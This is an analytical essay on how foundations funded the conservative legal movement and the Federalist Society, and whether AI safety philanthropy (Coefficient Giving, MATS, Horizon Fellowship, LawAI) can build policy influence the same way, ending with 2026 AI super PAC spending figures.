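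The 2022 draft of *Ideas Have Consequences* still listed conservative decisions in economics cases and laxer antitrust enforcement among its main results, but neither is in the published abstract. The absence of the antitrust claim is a little surprising, because antitrust was Manne's priority and the subject he used to raise money from corporations. It was probably dropped because there were too few cases. The main comparison had only 313 antitrust votes, so the published version cannot rule out a fairly large effect.

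Revisions like these are normal and are a reason to trust the published version more. But the estimate for agency votes tripled while other claims shrank. Results that change this much between drafts probably depend heavily on the choice of comparison group and weights.

Even the 10 per cent figure is uncertain. Ash, Chen and Naidu multiply a 5-point rise in conservative votes in economics cases by the 40 per cent of appeals judges who attended. The result is 2 points, a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. The 5 points come from the "whole career" column of the first table, where the range is −9 to 19. The same arithmetic applied to that range gives −17 to 38 per cent. The economists call the 5 points their most conservative estimate, and it is conservative in size, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

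### Trump's appointees on the appeals courts

The Federalist Society tried to influence who became a judge and whose respect judges wanted once on the bench. This influence is harder to study than the effect of a two-week course. The closest evidence comes from Trump's appointees, who are much more likely than earlier Republican nominees to be affiliated with the Society, according to Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler.

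Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler, two political scientists at Princeton, examined 32,771 published decisions by three-judge appeals panels from 2017 to 2025. They used a language model to label each result liberal or conservative under fixed rules, such as always counting a ruling for a criminal defendant as liberal. They then compared panels where Trump had appointed all the Republican judges with panels where he had appointed none of them.

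| Panel | Conservative results, Republican seats all Trump's | Conservative results, Republican seats all other presidents' |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 68.6 per cent | 71.6 per cent |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 59.8 per cent | 62.1 per cent |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 50.3 per cent | 52.8 per cent |

Panels with Trump's appointees produced slightly fewer conservative results, but this may reflect the courts and years in which they sat. When the political scientists compared panels within the same court and year, no difference was larger than about 1.5 percentage points, and none was distinguishable from zero. Each additional Republican appointee, regardless of which president chose the judge, raised the chance of a conservative result by about 7 points. With all types of panel combined, the test could have reliably detected a Trump effect of about 2 points.

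The difference appears in individual votes. A Trump appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees was about 4 points more likely to vote conservatively than another Republican appointee in the same position. A stricter comparison of judges on the same panel gives a gap of about 3 points. In that comparison, the gap is 1.7 points when the panel has only one Democratic appointee, and there is no gap on panels of three Republican appointees.

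These votes rarely changed the result because they were mostly dissents. On panels with two Democratic appointees, Trump's appointees wrote a dissent in nearly 8 per cent of cases, compared with about 3.4 per cent for other Republican appointees. Trump's appointees also wrote more concurrences, which accept the result but give different reasons. Neither kind of opinion is binding, but later courts can use the arguments in both.

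This fits the hope of the Federalist Society's founders that a conservative audience would keep judges from drifting left. Judges are under the most pressure to go along when they are outnumbered on a panel, and Trump's appointees differ most in those cases. But ambition could produce the same pattern, since an appeals judge who hopes for a Supreme Court seat has reason to put conservative opinions on record. Part of the gap also comes from the most frequent dissenters. When the political scientists removed the quarter of judges who dissented most, the difference in dissents when outnumbered fell from 4.5 points to about 2. The gap in votes also disappeared under one of the six methods they tried for labelling results.

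The labels hide some of what the movement wanted. The rules count a ruling for a gun owner who claims a constitutional right as liberal, because it favours a person asserting a right against the government. So the political scientists also checked whether the person making the claim had won in cases on guns, religion and immigration. Among judges on the same panel, Trump's appointees were about 12 points more likely than other Republican appointees to side with people challenging gun laws in civil cases, 8 points more likely to side with Christian claimants, and 2 points less likely to side with immigrants. The estimates for guns and Christian claimants each depend on 30 or fewer cases in which judges on the same panel disagreed, so their exact size means little.

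Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler report a similar finding on religion from earlier research by Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Eric Posner. Trump's appointees were more likely than other Republican appointees to support Christian plaintiffs who said the government had restricted their religious practice. Gun and religion cases together made up less than 5 per cent of appeals court decisions in these years, so a difference there could matter a great deal to the movement while hardly affecting the average.

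None of this directly tests the Society's influence. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler grouped judges by the president who appointed them, not by Society membership, and the Society had also supplied judges to earlier Republican presidents. If membership made every Republican president's appointees more conservative, comparing Trump's appointees with George W. Bush's would miss most of the effect.

In their longer record, panels of three Republican appointees were only about 5 percentage points more likely than panels of three Democratic appointees to reach a conservative result in 1970. By 2025 the gap was about 20 points. All-Republican panels had moved right by about 2 points a decade, and all-Democratic panels had moved left by about 1. The patrons may have contributed, since the gap opened in the same decades in which they built their movement, but the two parties were also moving apart on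 nearly everything else. The leftward drift on the Democratic side suggests that some of the widening would have happened without the patrons.

### The courts without the patrons

No study measures how American courts would have differed if Olin, Bradley and Scaife had never funded the movement, and the statistical methods in these studies are poorly suited to that question. To isolate the effect of Manne's course, Ash, Chen and Naidu subtract whatever changed for a whole court in a given year. That suits their purpose, but it also removes any influence that reached every judge on the court at once. If lawyers learned economics at an Olin program and used it in their briefs, judges across the court would read them, and the subtraction would remove the effect. The patrons' full influence could therefore be much larger than the effect of the course.

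The foundations' effect could also be smaller than the timing suggests. Law schools already wanted social science, and corporations gave money to the course themselves, so judges might have met the same ideas a few years later without the foundations. The study can't show how many years that would have taken. Hollis-Brusky traced the Federalist Society's ideas into Supreme Court opinions, but that work has the same limit.

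The network's influence on who became a judge is even harder to measure, because that would require knowing whom each president would have chosen without it and how those people would have voted. Conservative lawyers helped to defeat Harriet Miers's nomination to the Supreme Court, and Samuel Alito, who was nominated in her place, wrote the opinion that overturned *Roe*. Miers never became a judge, so there are no rulings of hers to compare with his.

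## Does the case refute the claim that foundations tame movements?

People who hold the taming claim argue that patrons steer the groups they fund towards moderate, professional work, that this weakens the groups, and that money from elites therefore cannot produce large change. They would have expected the conservative legal movement to fade, and it did not. Nobody can say, though, how American courts would look if the patrons had not funded it.

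Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made the classic version of the claim in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), arguing that disruption wins benefits for the poor and that building organisations weakens disruption. Later scholars blamed funders in particular, including Karen Ferguson on the Ford Foundation and Black Power, Erica Kohl-Arenas on California's farm workers, and Megan Ming Francis on the early NAACP. All of them studied poor or excluded people who depended on much richer patrons.

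Scholars argued over Piven and Cloward's book throughout the 1980s. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture notes on social movements, the outcome was that taming does happen, but organisations sometimes help groups to win, depending on the movement and the circumstances. The claim was therefore already doubtful as a universal rule before anyone applied it to conservative lawyers.

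### Can elite money produce large change?

The conclusion that elite money cannot produce large change looks false. The best evidence against it is the Pacific Legal Foundation's property-rights campaign, which succeeded without much popular support. Its lawyers did need voters to elect Reagan, but that supports only the much weaker claim that elite money cannot do everything by itself.

The history of the NAACP also fits the claim poorly. In the 1910s and 1920s its leaders put lynching and mob violence first. Francis, in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), argues that a small left-wing foundation, the Garland Fund, changed this by tying the largest grant the NAACP had ever received to a campaign on education. She sorted the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 by topic. Racial violence was the most common topic until the late 1920s, and discussion of education grew rapidly around 1930,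 when the grant was arranged. The minutes show when the agenda changed but not why, so her argument depends mainly on the letters between the two organisations.

The education campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. Francis told Grossmann (2019), in *How Philanthropy Diverts Social Movements*, that she does not doubt the ruling's importance. She objects that the NAACP's leaders had wanted to fight a different campaign, and that winning on schools did not later bring protection from racial violence. She calls this "movement capture", meaning that funders used their money to influence the decisions of a group that needed it. Her claim is more careful than the one about large change, because funders can help a movement win a major victory and still capture it by influencing which goal it pursues.

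Somin, summarising Teles, writes that the founders of the Institute for Justice deliberately imitated the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which had looked for clients whom the white public would find sympathetic. That fund grew out of the legal department that the Garland grant had helped to enlarge. So one of the most admired conservative law firms took its methods from an organisation that Francis considers captured.

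### Did the patrons steer their grantees?

The conservative patrons did use their power over grantees, and cut off many of the first law firms and the American Enterprise Institute. But they pushed grantees towards professional work without pushing them towards moderation. Horowitz wanted better lawyers so that the movement could win bigger arguments, and the institute lost its grants because its patrons thought it was not conservative enough. Law and economics did become more moderate, but not because its patrons pushed it that way.

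The taming claim better fits the foundations that funded the civil rights movement. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) compared newspaper reports of protests with grant records. According to a University of Wisconsin summary of their results, outside money came after protest. The money went mostly to moderate organisations, and it fell after 1973, once disruption had died down. Herbert Haines (1984) found that funding for moderate Black organisations rose as other groups became more militant. It seems some donors funded moderates because radicals worried them.

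Even here the evidence is mixed. Jenkins and Eckert also found that donors apparently gave some grants to known militant groups as real support, and the money does not seem to have distracted the movement from Black Power. Ferguson criticizes Ford more harshly. According to the African American Intellectual History Society's *Politics and Power*, she shows that Ford under McGeorge Bundy wanted to help individual Black Americans rise, while the activists wanted to transform society.

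Conservative donors had no comparable reason to prefer moderates. Nobody at Olin was afraid of the Federalist Society.

### Did patronage weaken the groups?

The business donors of the 1970s did weaken some of their grantees. Somin reports Teles's finding that the first conservative firms sometimes had to drop promising economic liberty cases that threatened powerful backers. This is the closest the history comes to taming, although the donors were protecting their own profits and had no particular interest in making the lawyers moderate. Business money cannot be the whole explanation for the firms' weakness, because Pacific Legal took it too and still won in the Supreme Court.

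Kohl-Arenas found a similar limit among the foundations that funded California's farm worker movement. She told Grossmann that the Rosenberg Foundation was important in training leaders before the movement took off. Its trustees willingly funded housing, health and education, but had no interest in strikes or picket lines. When violence broke out on the picket lines, foundations withdrew or insisted on funding only service centres. She argues that foundations will challenge the economic arrangements that produced their wealth only up to a point.

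She concludes that foundations did not destroy the movement, and that its nonprofits became a safe place to retreat to when the fight got hard. That is milder than the title of Grossmann's interview might suggest. César Chávez, the farm workers' leader, understood the terms of foundation funding and called those nonprofits the "Hustling Arm of the Union".

The later conservative firms avoided the problem because most of their donors had no stake in the particular case. Somin notes that much of the Institute for Justice's work now opposes powerful businesses.

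Patronage may also have weakened the right by cutting its professionals off from conservative voters. In an Inside Philanthropy interview (Callahan, *What Can Philanthropy Do to Curb Polarization?*), Teles says that since the 1960s foundations have made it possible to start an advocacy group without recruiting members. He thinks this encouraged an economic policy on the right that suited libertarian donors better than conservative voters, especially on trade and on benefits such as Social Security. Teles and Robert Saldin, quoted in Hartmann, write that donors' money gave conservative intellectuals "a buffer from the conservative mass public". Most of those intellectuals did not foresee Trump's rise in 2016, and they failed to stop him.

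Teles accepts that dependence on foundations makes it hard to be a grassroots movement. He thinks the campaign to let cities build more housing benefited from being short of foundation money, because it had to rely on volunteers. The legal movement has suffered somewhat from lacking a grassroots base since Trump turned on the Federalist Society. But this isn't quite taming, because the patrons didn't hold the lawyers back from mobilising voters. They funded the lawyers well enough that they never had to try.

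### Was there anything to tame?

A defender of the taming claim could accept nearly all of this and still call the case irrelevant. Piven and Cloward were writing about people whose power lay in their ability to cause trouble, and a law professor with an Olin grant had no such power to lose. In *Long Before McCutcheon, Conservatives Invested in Pushing Our Legal Culture Rightward* (Holland, 2014), Teles says his book is about an elite mobilisation, which he separates from the popular reaction against the Court's rulings on church and state that helped to mobilise the Christian right.

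The timing also differed, since civil rights protesters were already in the streets when large grants arrived, whereas conservative donors paid for many of their movement's organisations from the beginning. Tactics mattered too. Francis mentions Ben Marquez's argument that Ford directed much of the energy of Chicano activists into lawsuits. Funding lawsuits can divert people who might otherwise have marched, but it could not have diverted conservative lawyers who had wanted to sue all along.

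Patrons and grantees also mostly wanted the same things. According to Francis, funders have the most influence over a group when it is young, has few other possible donors or has shaky finances. The Federalist Society fitted this description in its first years, but there is little sign that Olin changed its agenda, probably because the foundation liked the agenda the students already had.

Conservative grantees may have disagreed with their funders without saying so openly. The NAACP's leaders never flatly refused the Garland Fund's terms, and Francis found their objections only by reading both organisations' archives side by side. When Teles worked in Olin's archives, he was mainly asking how the movement grew. Someone looking for projects that grantees never proposed because they knew no donor would fund them might find a few.

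I think much of the objection is right. The history of the conservative lawyers cannot show that a protest movement could safely take foundation money. The campaign against abortion, the nearest conservative equivalent to a protest movement, cannot test this either, because it did not depend on Olin or Scaife. But if the claim that foundations tame movements applies only to protest movements, it cannot be used to warn professional groups that never planned to disrupt anything.

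A better test would be a movement that campaigned in public and depended on a foundation. One possible example is the campaign to ban advertising by fossil fuel companies. *Foundations as policy entrepreneurs in the climate movement* (2025) finds that the KR Foundation, a Danish climate funder, helped the campaign by connecting groups, spreading what they had learned and expanding local efforts. But here too, the foundation and the activists seem to have agreed on the aim.

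### What the helpful patrons did differently

| Patron and grantee | Did they share aims? | Who chose the work? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and the first conservative law firms | Partly; donors also had profits to protect | Donors often influenced the choice of cases | Some firms dropped promising cases |
| Olin and the Federalist Society | Yes | The Society | It grew into a national network |
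| Garland Fund and the NAACP | Partly; they disagreed about priorities | The fund chose the issue | *Brown*, but less work on racial violence |
| Rosenberg Foundation and the farm workers | Yes on housing, health and education; no on strikes | The foundation decided what it would pay for | Early help, then withdrawal from the conflict |

The helpful patrons stayed for a long time. Olin supported the Federalist Society for two decades, while the Garland Fund promised the NAACP about $100,000 but delivered less than $30,000 after losing money in the Depression. Kohl-Arenas says that joint funding ventures among foundations rarely last more than about five years. If the groups involved disagree, they can spend most of that time negotiating a compromise, which usually leaves out the weaker groups' more radical demands.

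Teles sees a lasting difference between right and left here, and his article *Foundations, Organizational Maintenance, and Partisan Asymmetry* (2016) covers the same subject. He told Holland that liberal donors want figures showing results within two or three years, though changing people's ideas takes decades. Hertel-Fernandez's *Explaining Liberal Policy Woes in the States* describes a similar gap in state politics, where conservatives have spent four decades building organisations and liberals have tried to do the same but faltered. But impatience for results cannot be a fixed trait of liberal donors, since Olin's officers had taken Ford's grants to liberal scholars and litigators as their model.

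The conservative foundations were selective about whom they funded but then gave their grantees a lot of freedom, while the harmful patrons did more of their steering after making grants. The foundations found it easier to give this freedom because the work was distant from their donors' short-term interests. For example, a foundation with no taxi company to protect can let the lawyers it funds sue over taxi licences.

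These features usually came together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. I suspect shared aims did, because a donor who already agrees with a grantee loses little by leaving it alone. Law and economics at the elite schools is a partial test of this. Olin gave it long support and a free hand, but the professors did not fully share Olin's politics, and the field flourished while drifting away from what Olin wanted. The Garland Fund had nothing to gain financially from school cases, but it insisted on choosing the issue, and the NAACP won a historic victory in a fight its leaders had not put first. In both cases, the difference in aims affected the direction of the work much more than its strength.

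## The case for building AI safety policy in the same way

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, studied the conservative legal movement before it made most of its AI safety grants. Muehlhauser, who picked his cases partly for their similarity to AI risk research, concluded in 2017 that a small group of funders had criticised their own joint strategy, changed course and succeeded as a result. More broadly, he found that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses and research centers, and that these often work.

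He planned to spend fewer than ten hours studying the conservative legal movement, and accepted Teles's account and lessons as "a reasonable best guess" for an outsider. He studied only the bioethics case fairly thoroughly, and warned that his impressions of the others were more likely to be mistaken.

Muehlhauser later ran the foundation's grants for AI governance and policy. He handled the American part until July 2026, when Caleb Watney took it over, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Open Philanthropy also included the study in a reading list on its approach to giving. But the foundation had made AI risk a high priority in 2016, before the study came out. It also already favoured what it calls hits-based giving, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. This is close to Teles's spread betting.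 The legal history probably reassured a funder already inclined to give this way, and it is hard to point to a grant that depended on it.

### What the funders have built

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety research, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. That month's commitments exceed the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had given the field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, and are close to the total the Olin Foundation gave away in its lifetime, before adjusting for inflation. Coefficient's totals don't show policy work separately, so they are a poor guide to how much it spends on influencing officials.

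The biggest grants it names went to technical research. Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, received $160 million. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Olin also paid for scholarship first, but it was spreading a method that Coase, Posner and others had already worked out, whereas much of the AI money pays people to look for a method.

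The two fields seem to have been ready to use more money for similar reasons. Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that by early 2025 technical AI safety mainly lacked funding and talent, and was no longer short of useful lines of research. Coefficient's grants for such research rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year. Early law and economics also had plenty of work for newcomers. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, compared writing its first articles to "knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat" (quoted in Muehlhauser).

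MATS, a mentoring program for new AI safety researchers, is the closest equivalent to Manne's courses for law professors. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the student project it grew out of, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows. It reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, who discloses that his wife works at MATS, cites this as proof that the benefits of early grants compound.

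The 80 per cent figure has the same weakness as Olin's count of its Yale fellows. MATS accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and many of the people it picks would presumably have found such work without it. Its alumni also end up in weaker positions than Manne's did. The professors he trained went back to law schools where most could expect to teach whatever they liked for decades. Many MATS alumni work for AI companies, which can overrule or dismiss them.

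The Horizon Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy funded early on, is the closest counterpart to the Federalist Society. It places experts in AI, biotechnology and similar subjects in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, reports that more than 80 fellows had taken up placements since 2022 and that another 35 would follow in 2026. Like the Society, Horizon finds people whom busy officials would struggle to find, and in effect vouches for them.

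A law student who spent her evenings on the separation of powers gave employers evidence of her convictions, but a Horizon fellowship doesn't. Horizon offers a paid route into a Washington career, and according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, applicants need knowledge of a technology but no previous policy experience. An office that takes a fellow learns that she understands AI, but not what she thinks about catastrophic risk. That may be why offices of both parties will take fellows, but it also means the program can't reliably supply officials who share its funders' aims. Congressional aides, unlike judges, can also lose their jobs at the next election.

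The Institute for Progress plays part of the role the Manhattan Institute did, supplying worked-out policy proposals. Watney co-founded it in 2022, with early support from Coefficient. He describes the task of philanthropy in AI policy as putting "well-vetted ideas on the shelf", which is roughly what James Piereson thought Olin was doing. But the institute's purpose is to speed up scientific and industrial progress, and it works on immigration and research funding as well as AI. Olin dropped the American Enterprise Institute over its politics, whereas Coefficient has put Watney in charge of its American AI policy grants even though his own think tank was never mainly about AI safety.

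AI law groups are a poor match for the conservative law firms. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025, and its research fellowship received 9.5 times as many applications as in 2024, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*. LawAI mainly does research, advises governments, universities and companies, and runs fellowships and events, so it is more like an Olin center than the Institute for Justice. Conservative lawyers had a constitution and two centuries of precedent to reinterpret in court, but legislatures and regulators have only begun to write AI law, so it makes sense for lawyers to advise the people drafting it.

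Coefficient's approach to grantmaking is fairly close to Olin's. Berger says Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well and funds a range of approaches. He warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". But Michael Joyce and Richard Larry had known many of their grantees for years, while a typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. One $10 million grant, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute, went through 12 days after the first conversation.

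Funding quickly makes it harder to know grantees well, and there is an acute shortage of people to judge them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post advertising jobs at Coefficient, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that only a tiny number of advisers can vet the projects. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient also names staff time as the main limit on its work.

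### Why work through experts?

Much of the case for an elite strategy is that officials who need rules in a hurry turn to whoever already has a plan. Bioethics is the best example in Muehlhauser's study. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 with foundation money, and its early recruits wrote the Belmont Report, the federal statement of principles for research on human subjects. Hospital ethics committees spread in much the same way. In 1983 a survey of more than 400 larger hospitals found that 4.3 per cent had one. A presidential commission published a model bill for creating them, and by 1985, 60 per cent of hospitals had committees.

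AI safety groups, like the bioethicists, took up a neglected subject. Campos and Schiff point out that the AI safety groups predate most of the academic and official bodies that now deal with AI risk. When ChatGPT alarmed politicians in 2023, the field had few experts, and governments sought them all out.

None of this rules out building a mass movement as well. But Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI and is sympathetic to safety policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a popular campaign for it would do more harm than good.

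His first reason is that nobody yet knows which policies would help most. The right rule depends on how good Chinese models are, and on whether progress comes mainly from training a model or from running it for longer. In 2023 a movement might have demanded a pause on models as capable as GPT-4, or special rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Leicht thinks a movement built on either demand would be unworkable today. Experts can drop an outdated proposal in a week, but members who have marched for it are likely to see the change as a betrayal.

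The Federalist Society's history supports him here. Its members moved from judicial restraint to originalism, and the Society kept growing. That change would have been much harder for a mass organisation that had spent the 1980s promising voters that judges would leave elected politicians alone.

Leicht also thinks a movement needs a visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their supporters because everyone can see whether fewer people die, but nobody can see whether the risk of an AI catastrophe has fallen. He expects members to drift towards causes they can see, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies. This would be movement capture by its members, whereas Francis described the capture of the NAACP by its funders.

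His last reason is credibility. Politicians care about a few thousand activists mainly as a sign of what many other voters think. If they discover that foundations created the activists, they may also doubt that other voters share the activists' views, even where they do. Protesters' mistakes would also damage the credibility of the researchers and lawyers who deal quietly with officials. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates in other movements, but only if the public can tell the two apart, which is difficult when the same donors pay for both.

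This last reason is the weakest, because it is mostly a forecast. The main harm Leicht cites came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, who was a donor, not a protester. Working through insiders also damages credibility somewhat. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration watch where AI safety money goes and dismiss much of the advice they can trace to it. The Horizon fellowships attract the same suspicion, as in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

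Coefficient's own record also complicates Leicht's argument. Berger counts the campaign to build more housing among its biggest successes, and says its early grants to organisers and advocates made it the largest funder of that movement. Leicht could reply that housing campaigners have one steady demand and can measure their progress by counting new homes. His objection is therefore strongest against a broad movement for AI safety. He recommends narrower groups, such as the youth organisation Encode, that speak for people with a particular stake in AI.

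### What the strategy can show by late 2026

Staffing is the easiest result to document. The Washington Examiner, which is hostile to the program and so unlikely to flatter it, reports that Horizon has placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, in the Defense and Commerce departments and in the White House. The Heritage Foundation and the RAND Corporation have recruited fellows too. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, calls the program one of the best bets for supporting new talent in its field, largely because of such placements.

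Placements, like amicus briefs, are easy to count, but no public record shows which laws or decisions the fellows changed, and some offices would have found technical help elsewhere. TechCongress, a separate fellowship, reports in *Where They're Serving* that it placed 15 technologists with members and committees of Congress in 2026. That was its sixteenth cohort, so demand in Congress for such people predates Horizon.

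The evidence of access is firmer in Europe. Christoph Winter, LawAI's director, advised the European AI Office on legal questions about its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. He also testified before the European Parliament. An official role in drafting the code is closer to influence than a job in a congressional office, although we can't tell from it which clauses would be different without him.

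The link to government testing bodies is mainly through their staff. Paul Christiano, one of the three people whom Campos and Schiff credit with reshaping the field after 2015, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Irving was chief scientist at the British institute before he started Resolution. Berger says that MATS alumni are a meaningful share of the safety staff at some government institutes.

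It is much less clear that the funders caused these bodies to exist. Campos and Schiff treat the American institute as evidence that the field's concepts had reached policy. But Britain and the United States both announced their institutes in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, when any government might have wanted the new systems tested anyway. The field's ideas probably had more effect on what the institutes tested than on whether they opened.

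People can still make good use of an institution they did not create. Environmental groups played almost no part in creating the 1969 law that requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects, and at first they saw little value in it. They later found they could sue agencies over missing or inaccurate assessments, and these lawsuits became one of their most important tools.

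The testing bodies are still small. LawAI (2026) puts the budget of the American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at roughly $10 million a year, a twentieth of the pay that one company reportedly offered a single researcher. Coefficient committed about 35 times the center's annual budget in August 2026. The Trump administration took the word "safety" out of the center's name in 2025, so gains of this kind can shrink when a new administration takes office.

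Influence is easier to trace in state law because there is a public record of who backed a bill. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which often means helping to write it. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. One of its co-sponsors was an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that Encode co-sponsored. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Expert advocates clearly helped to produce the law, though they got less than they first asked for.

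In July 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which could have blocked the bill. Leicht credits genuine popular opposition, which reached senators through the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and he uses the episode to warn against manufacturing public support. The episode also suggests that the insiders' success with SB 53 depended partly on voters they had not organised.

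The documented effects are not all necessarily good. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in the company's early years. According to Campos and Schiff, critics within the field think the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI development, while defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over its approach to safety. Anyone who accepts the first defence should also ask how many of the fellows would have reached Washington without the fellowships.

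## The case that AI safety lacks the conditions that made it work

Some people who want stricter rules for AI think working through insiders has already failed. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, blames insularity. For years, researchers, company executives and a few officials discussed catastrophic risk among themselves. They avoided publicity, partly because they feared attention would start a race to build the most dangerous systems. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But the essay argues that their silence left industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent people to shape public opinion.

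The essay contrasts two events in San Francisco. In March, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In April, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and strangers on Reddit and Instagram cheered. Transformer condemns the attack but takes the cheering as a sign that anger at AI companies extends far beyond people who worry about extinction. It proposes a coalition with parents, workers and neighbours of data centres, in which catastrophic risk would be one concern among several. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, says Congress will act on AI one way or another, and whichever constituencies turn up will influence the result.

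Many insiders accept part of this argument. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts about the movement's mistakes, and insularity and overly theoretical arguments were among the most common answers, though they reached no consensus. Social Change Lab, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, called most of the field's advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The April essay makes a weaker case for what would work better. It declares the insider approach a failure without mentioning California's SB 53, and it names no safety law that a popular campaign has won.

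Conservative lawyers in the 1980s were about as insular as AI safety groups are now, and it did them little harm. But they had decades to wait, donors who liked their conclusions, a party that came to want their judges, and lifetime judgeships to fill. AI safety groups have less of each of these advantages.

### Decades to wait

The Federalist Society began in 1982. Antonin Scalia, an early supporter, reached the Supreme Court four years later, but the Society had not made his career. Samuel Alito, who joined the Court in 2006, had been a member for years but finished law school before the Society existed. Neil Gorsuch, who joined in 2017, was the first conservative justice young enough to have encountered it in law school. For each appointment, the last column of the table counts the same number of years from 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI risk a high priority.

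| Milestone | Year | Years after 1982 | Same interval after 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alito joins the Court | 2006 | 24 | 2040 |
| Gorsuch joins the Court | 2017 | 35 | 2051 |
| *Dobbs* overrules *Roe* | 2022 | 40 | 2056 |

Most forecasts made in 2026 allow less time than this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). In July, about 1,900 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus collectively predicted the first general AI system for October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest date of the three, with the median expert expecting such AI in 2050 if it arrives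 this century. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI must outdo a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Those dates fall 12, 16 and 34 years after 2016. Only 34 years would be long enough to reach the equivalent of Alito's appointment, and it is one year too short for Gorsuch's. Rules would also have to be in force before the systems they cover arrive, so the time available is shorter in each case.

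However, the 35 years were for the slowest route, training students and waiting for them to rise. Other parts of the conservative movement worked faster. The Center for Individual Rights won its case for the Virginia students in 1995, six years after it opened, by persuading judges who were already on the bench. Manne's course for sitting judges began two years after Olin's first grant to him, and it probably changed some of their decisions within a few years.

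AI safety groups can also teach people already in office, but Manne's job was easier because his subject was settled and the judges he taught would stay on the bench for decades.

Funders could find out fairly cheaply whether quick teaching works. If a course for regulators or congressional staff had more applicants than places, the organisers could admit people by lottery, then compare what those admitted and those turned away wrote into bills, rules and hearing questions over the next few years. This would be a cleaner test than the economists had with Manne's course, which admitted people first come, first served. For the slower route, the Horizon Institute could publish how many of its first fellows, who started work in 2022, now hold posts with the authority to make decisions.

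### Rich opponents

The legal movement's economic ideas suited its funders, whereas safety rules would cost AI companies money. In 2026 some of the industry's investors and executives spent heavily to keep such rules light. Their main vehicle was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It supports a single national law that would override state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each.

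Anthropic supports a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the network $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total.

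| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
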